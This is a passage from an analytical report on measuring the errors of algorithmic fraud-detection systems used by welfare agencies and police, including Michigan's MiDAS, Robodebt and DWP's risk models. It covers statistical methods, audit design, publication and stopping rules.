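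Offering an appeal does little by itself for an agency's reputation. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes three surveys in which more than 3,200 people in the US and Britain chose between a slow human decision on benefits and a faster AI decision with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients were warier of the AI than other people. Telling some participants that they could appeal to a human raised their trust only slightly. Similarly, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios found in 2020 that several designs for appealing social media moderation decisions did not make the process seem fairer.

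Both results concern imagined or simulated appeals. A person who reads one sentence about an appeal can't tell whether anyone will answer the phone, and recipients have good reason to doubt it. A working appeal might earn more trust, but it would be worth having even if it didn't, because it gives people their money back.

Design research has mostly produced principles so far. *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, recommends explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. It also recommends that developers involve the people affected from the start. MiDAS failed even though it had a questionnaire, notices and an appeal, so an agency should test the whole route before launch. It could ask former claimants to contest a false flag using only the real letter and the real phone line, and count how many succeed.

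The 2026 research focuses more on errors that affect thousands of people at once. Gilman argues that individual hearings can't correct a system whose workings stay hidden, and recommends testing fraud systems before agencies use them. Carney imagines a new Australian scheme with all of Robodebt's flaws except its illegality, and asks whether the reforms since Robodebt would stop it. He concludes that individuals would now have a decent route to review, but they still might not learn how the system worked, and one person's successful challenge wouldn't reliably lead to corrections for everyone else.

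A fairly simple remedy for that last problem is for reviewers who overturn a flag to record whether the cause was peculiar to that person, like Denise's brother's car, or a rule that the agency applies to others, like averaging wages. In the second case, the agency should find everyone flagged under the same rule, pause the consequences and review their cases without waiting for appeals. If the agency thinks the reviewer is wrong, it should have to appeal promptly and publish the result. In Michigan, only about one case in fourteen led to an appeal, so a remedy limited to people who appealed would have missed nearly everyone.

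The threat of damages might make agencies more careful. Qian (2026), in *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System*, argues that courts should hold agencies liable for negligence in how they design and run algorithmic systems, as English judges did in the 1970s for careless prison officers and building inspectors. The Robodebt class action included a negligence claim, but the parties settled before a court ruled on it. Lawsuits are slow, and in both Michigan and Australia most of the people affected never filed or registered a claim, so liability would help most if it persuaded agencies to phone people before taking their money.

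## Measuring errors after deployment

Agencies in Michigan and Australia repeated the same mistake for years, partly because most of the people they wronged never appealed. Fraudsters whom an agency misses are even less likely to report the error. To measure its error rates, an agency therefore has to look for errors among both the people it flagged and those it didn't.

### What an agency doesn't know

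Suppose the agency in the million-person example properly investigates all 10,890 flags and finds that 900 were right. It then knows its PPV. It also knows its false positive rate almost exactly, even though it has checked nobody else, because the 9,990 false flags come to 1.0% of the innocent people whether it missed 100 targets or 1,000.

Suppose an agency has found 900 fraud cases, all by investigating people its system flagged. It can't work out the system's sensitivity, the share of all fraud cases that were flagged, because it doesn't know how many the system missed. If the system missed 100, its sensitivity is 90%, but if it missed 1,000, its sensitivity is only 47%. If the agency counts only the 900 cases it knows about, it will calculate a sensitivity of 100%, because all of them were flagged.

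Selective labels do more damage when the agency retrains its model. Suppose 1,000 people are defrauding another agency, half by hiding a partner and half by hiding earnings. The model flags 450 of those hiding a partner and 50 of those hiding earnings, so hidden partners are nine times as common as hidden earnings in the agency's records. A model trained on those records will give more weight to signs of a partner, such as somebody else's car, and next year's investigations will find even fewer hidden earnings. If the developers also label everyone without a flag as honest, the training data will include 450 people with hidden earnings as examples of honest people. The new model may still do well in tests, because the tests use the same records.

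### Looking for missed targets

The agency could estimate how many targets it missed by checking unflagged people at random. In the main example, only about one unflagged person in 10,000 is a target, so finding 30 of them would take roughly 300,000 checks. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 30 runs from 20 to 43, so the agency could conclude only that it had missed between 67 and 141 targets and that its sensitivity was between 86% and 93%. The DWP paid councils £21.43 for each housing benefit review, according to its circular *A9/2020* (2020). At that price, 300,000 checks would cost £6.4 million.

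Measuring errors through random checks takes far fewer checks when targets are more common. The DWP measures fraud and error across the benefits system by reviewing about 12,900 randomly chosen claims, or 0.05% of the total, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*. Staff ask each claimant for evidence such as a tenancy agreement. If 2% of claims were fraudulent, a sample of that size would include about 258 fraudulent claims. In the main example, it would include about 13 targets, and the system would probably have missed only one or two of them.

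The agency can save money by checking more of the people who scored just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 people are in that band, including 60 of the 100 missed targets. Checking half the band would find about 30 targets with 10,000 checks, instead of the 300,000 needed if the agency checked unflagged people at random. But the agency also needs to sample the other 969,110 unflagged people, because checks within the band don't measure how many targets it missed outside it. It then has to weight the results. Each target found in the band counts as two, because the agency checked half the band. If it also checks 10,000 of the others, each target found there counts as 97. It will probably find none, and it still won't know whether it missed a few low-scoring targets or a couple of hundred.

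Outcomes from an independent source can measure sensitivity without random checks. If payroll records arrive a year late and expose 50 people who were committing fraud, and the system had flagged 40 of them at the time, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. This estimate will be too high if payroll records mostly expose the kind of fraud that the model already finds easily, because both would miss other cases, such as people who work for cash.

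Officers also need to judge audited cases in the same way as flagged ones. The legal campaign group Foxglove spent three years investigating a DWP algorithm that it suspected of targeting disabled people. Foxglove reports in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that caseworkers received a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases and never saw the scores. It concluded that the score didn't appear to control who was investigated. A mixed queue is a good design for an audit, because an officer who doesn't know which cases are high-risk can't go easier on the others.

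### What appeals leave out

Appeals are easy to count, but they can understate errors because many wrongly flagged people may never appeal. Suppose 5% of the 9,990 wrongly flagged people appeal and 80% of them win. The agency overturns about 400 flags, or 3.7% of the total. Although 92% of its flags were wrong, the agency could truthfully report that 96% of them had stood.

Michigan's real figures show a similar gap. About 7% of the fraud cases were appealed, and only 8% of appeals upheld the finding. If that rate held for all appeals, they overturned less than 7% of the findings, while the state's own review reversed about 70% of the rest.

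The share of appeals that succeed isn't a reliable measure of the error rate. In Michigan it was higher than the error rate among people who hadn't appealed, probably because people with strong cases were more likely to appeal. It can also be much too low if appeals are hard to win. In July 2025 the British welfare minister Stephen Timms told Parliament that the number of data errors was "very small", and pointed out that staff had upheld fewer than 1% of claimants' disputes about payroll data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025). If staff investigated each dispute afresh, this is some evidence that the data are good. But if they only confirmed that the Department for Work and Pensions' figure matched the one the employer had sent, they would have missed any mistake the employer made. The figure also leaves out claimants who never noticed an error.

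A small random review would be much more informative than either number. If the agency in the main example thoroughly investigated 200 randomly chosen flags, it would find about 183 wrong. The confidence interval for the share of wrong flags would run from 87% to 95%, which is precise enough to show that something has to change.

### What small counts can show

When a system makes few errors, its error rate is harder to measure. The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in a year, which is too few to estimate an error rate precisely and far too few to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

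| Measure | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alerts per million faces | 3.2 | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 0.48% | 0.23% to 0.88% |
| Share of false alerts that involved Black people | 80% | 44% to 97% |

The first two intervals cover the long-run averages that could plausibly produce a count of ten. If the cameras averaged 4.8 false alerts per year, a year with ten or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. If they averaged 18.4, a year with ten or fewer would be just as unusual. The true average is probably between the two.

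Finding no errors in an audit also leaves some uncertainty about the true error rate. If that rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. An agency that audits 3,000 unflagged people and finds no targets can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is a target. In the main example, there could still be 989 missed targets, and sensitivity could be as low as 48%.

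Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in London were Black. The Metropolitan Police said this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant, the BBC reported. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. That calculation requires an estimate of how many of the ten would have been Black if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

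At the 2021 census, about 13.5% of Londoners were Black. If the crowds that passed the cameras had the same make-up, the chance of eight or more of the ten false alerts involving Black people would be about one in 260,000. But police choose where to park the vans, so the crowds may have been very different. The watchlist also affects who is wrongly flagged, because a false alert happens when a passer-by resembles somebody on it. By a standard exact test, eight out of ten is significant only if the expected share is below 44%. Anyone who calls the result insignificant should publish the comparison they used.

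If the expected share was 50%, chance would produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, 11% of the time. The police could correctly say that the result wasn't statistically significant, but that wouldn't show that the software was fair. The best estimate would be that it wrongly flagged Black people at four times the rate of everyone else, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 39 times. If the true rate were double, a test on ten false alerts would detect the difference only about one time in ten.

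Under that assumption, the data rule out little except a false positive rate that is much lower for Black people. Adding the 17 further false alerts that the force recorded in the first ten months of 2026 would help, and controlled tests with volunteers could produce many more without police stopping anybody.

### Why housing benefit flags fell short of the pilot

Large samples can also mislead if nobody records what would have happened without the system. In 2019 the DWP tested a model that scored housing benefit claims by how likely the claimant's circumstances were to have changed. Sixteen councils reviewed high- and medium-risk claims. The DWP told councils that these reviews had changed the award in 64% of the high-risk cases and 22% of the medium-risk ones. It called the model "a good predictor" and paid for up to 200,000 reviews over the next six months.

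Over three years of real use, only about one review in three found a wrong award, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), which relies on data the group obtained from the DWP. The share of needless reviews had therefore risen from about a third to two thirds. Big Brother Watch put the cost of these needless reviews at £4.4 million, which matches some 205,000 reviews at £21.43 each. This figure excludes the time claimants spent finding documents.

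Even the one in three isn't a rate of fraud, because the rules in the DWP's *Appendix A* (2021) let a council count a review as finding a change when it discovers that it has been paying someone too little. A council can also record a success if it ends a claim because the claimant didn't reply. Some of those claimants may have been entitled to the money, so the share of flags that revealed a genuine overpayment was probably lower than a third.

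The hit rate may have fallen partly because councils that ran out of top-priority claims had to move on to the next-highest scores. If only about a quarter of the reviews were as productive as the pilot's high-risk cases, and the rest were like its medium-risk ones, the overall rate would be about one in three. The model also gave high scores to people in supported housing, whose claims were two to three times as likely to end. Many of these claims presumably end because the tenant moves on, and a review before then would find nothing wrong. HMRC's child benefit scheme also did worse in its rollout than in its pilot, but the causes may differ.

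A more favourable explanation is that the reviews worked. A claim that a council has just corrected is less likely to be wrong the next year, so effective reviews should lower later hit rates. The model did not account for recent reviews, although councils could choose to skip claims they had already checked.

Random reviews alongside the targeted ones could have separated these explanations. A hit rate of one in three would be impressive if random reviews had shown that 5% of all awards were wrong, but the model would be nearly useless if 30% were. The DWP could also have compared the model with simpler rules. In 2019 councils reviewed self-employed claimants whose reported earnings hadn't changed for a year, and 75% of those reviews changed the award, a higher share than in the model's pilot. Self-employed people's earnings rarely stay the same for a year, so the result is weak evidence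 of dishonesty, but the rule was good at finding awards that needed updating.

The DWP measures how well councils manage their claims by dividing the value of the reductions a council achieves by the value the DWP expected. This measure doesn't count needless reviews. In June 2025 the DWP told councils in *LA Welfare Direct 6/2025* (2025) that national performance on the scheme was "excellent", and the scheme was still running that December.

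Qian notes that Britain's data protection regulator found no evidence that the algorithms in the benefits system had caused undue harm. But that finding appeared in the DWP's accounts for 2022–23, before Big Brother Watch published the hit rate.

### What "three times more effective" means

The DWP says its Advances Model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample. The department's top official gave the first figures for the model's results in a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025). Over three years, officers rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculated that this was about 2,300 rejections a year, less than 0.2% of the number of advances paid. The DWP didn't tell Trendall whether the savings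 had covered the tool's cost.

Neither figure shows how many flags were right. A threefold improvement could mean that 3% of flags are right instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 20%. In the main example, the system has a PPV of 8.3% and the base rate is 0.1%, so its flags are right 83 times as often as random checks, but most of them are still wrong.

The exact figure, 2.9, is also hard to reconcile with the DWP's description of the control sample, which it says combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". With an equal mix, the ratio could not exceed 2 unless officers found more fraud in the general high-risk cases than in the high-risk half of the sample. For example, if 10% of the high-risk requests and none of the low-risk ones were fraudulent, the sample would contain 5% fraud, and the model would be only twice as good. The DWP probably gave the low-risk requests more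 weight so that the sample would represent all requests, but it doesn't explain how.

If it did, 2.9 is the PPV divided by the base rate. Combining that with 2,300 correct flags a year, and assuming 1.4 million requests, gives a range of possible results:

| If this share of requests is fraudulent | Share of flags that are right | Flags a year | Share of fraudulent requests caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
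| 0.5% | 1.5% | about 160,000 | 33% |
| 1% | 2.9% | about 80,000 | 17% |
| 5% | 14.5% | about 16,000 | 3% |

These calculations are rough, because 1.4 million is the number of advances paid, not requested, and an officer's refusal doesn't prove fraud. But they show that the published figures aren't enough to determine which row is closest to the truth. Determining that, even roughly, would require the number of requests the model flags, which the DWP withholds.

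The department doesn't know the base rate either. Schofield told MPs that it has no formal programme of random enquiries into advances, and infers the level of fraud from its wider statistics. It estimates that this fraud came to between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. The model stopped less than 3% of the fraud by value if the true figure was £60 million, but may have stopped most of it if the figure was near the bottom of the range.

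Schofield argues that the DWP's controls as a whole have prevented far more fraud than the model did directly. That is plausible, since the estimated level of fraud has fallen, but the fall doesn't show how much the model contributed. The DWP has since sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness, dated July 2026, so there may be newer figures than those given here.

### What to publish

In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked the DWP how many claims its AI models had referred for investigation each year, what share were upheld, and how both figures varied by protected characteristic. The department gave none of these numbers and replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). That wording is narrow, since the Advances Model sends requests to an officer who decides whether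 to pay, and the DWP evidently doesn't regard this as a fraud investigation.

A public report should answer Spencer's questions whatever the agency calls the referral. It should say how many people were screened, how many were flagged, how many underwent each action, and how many flags proved right, with "right" clearly defined. It should list underpayments, people who didn't reply and unfinished cases separately. It should also give the results of random audits and the weights used, how long innocent people waited for their money, and how many appeals were made and won. Each rate should have its denominator and an uncertainty interval, and be broken down by group where the numbers are large enough. The report should also date every change to the model, threshold or data, because without those dates readers can't tell whether a better hit rate came from a better system.

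The DWP's official record of the Advances Model withholds many details because, it says, publishing them could make fighting crime harder. That is a fair reason to keep the model's inputs secret, but publishing the number of flags and the share that were right wouldn't show fraudsters what to hide. Publishing sensitivity, the share of fraud a system catches, carries more risk, because news that it catches only 3% might encourage more people to try. An agency could publish that figure late or as a broad range, and show the exact number to an outside auditor.

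Confidential inspection can't fully replace publication. The IMA can't publish the classified evidence that reassured it about the Advances Model, so claimants have to trust its judgment without seeing that evidence.

### When to change the threshold or stop

An agency should decide in advance which results will make it act, because managers who have already announced savings from the system will find reasons to wait.

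| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The lowest-scoring flags are right too seldom to justify the action | Raise the threshold |
| People just below the threshold are targets often enough to justify the action | Lower the threshold, if staff can handle the extra flags |
| Even the highest-scoring flags don't justify the action | Stop the action and use a milder one |
| A faulty rule or data source affects many people | Pause every consequence that depends on it |
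| The agency can't measure its PPV by a set date | Switch the system off |

With the invented costs used earlier, a phone call is worthwhile if at least 4.8% of the people called are targets. If the agency investigates 400 of its lowest-scoring flags and finds ten targets, the rate is 2.5%, with an interval from 1.2% to about 4.5%. The whole interval is below 4.8%, so the agency should raise the threshold. If it found 15 targets instead, the interval would include 4.8%, and the agency should investigate more flags before deciding. The earlier audit just below the threshold found 30 targets in 10,000 checks, or 0.3%, which gives no reason to lower the threshold. An agency that repeats these tests every month should use wider intervals, as Foo and Chang did.

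An agency doesn't need a large sample to act on a faulty rule. Once HMRC knew that its travel data could miss a return journey, one family's boarding passes were enough to show that other families would have the same problem.

The DWP says it retrains the Advances Model if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. It sets no figure for either, and its record doesn't specify any result that would make it stop using the model. It could do better with a new AI model for choosing which Universal Credit claims to review, which it was testing in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). If it also reviews randomly chosen claims from the start, it can tell whether a later fall in the hit rate comes from a worse model or from fewer errors in the claims.

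The rule should also name an official who can halt new flags the same day. Otherwise an agency may keep opening cases after it knows something is wrong, as HMRC did.
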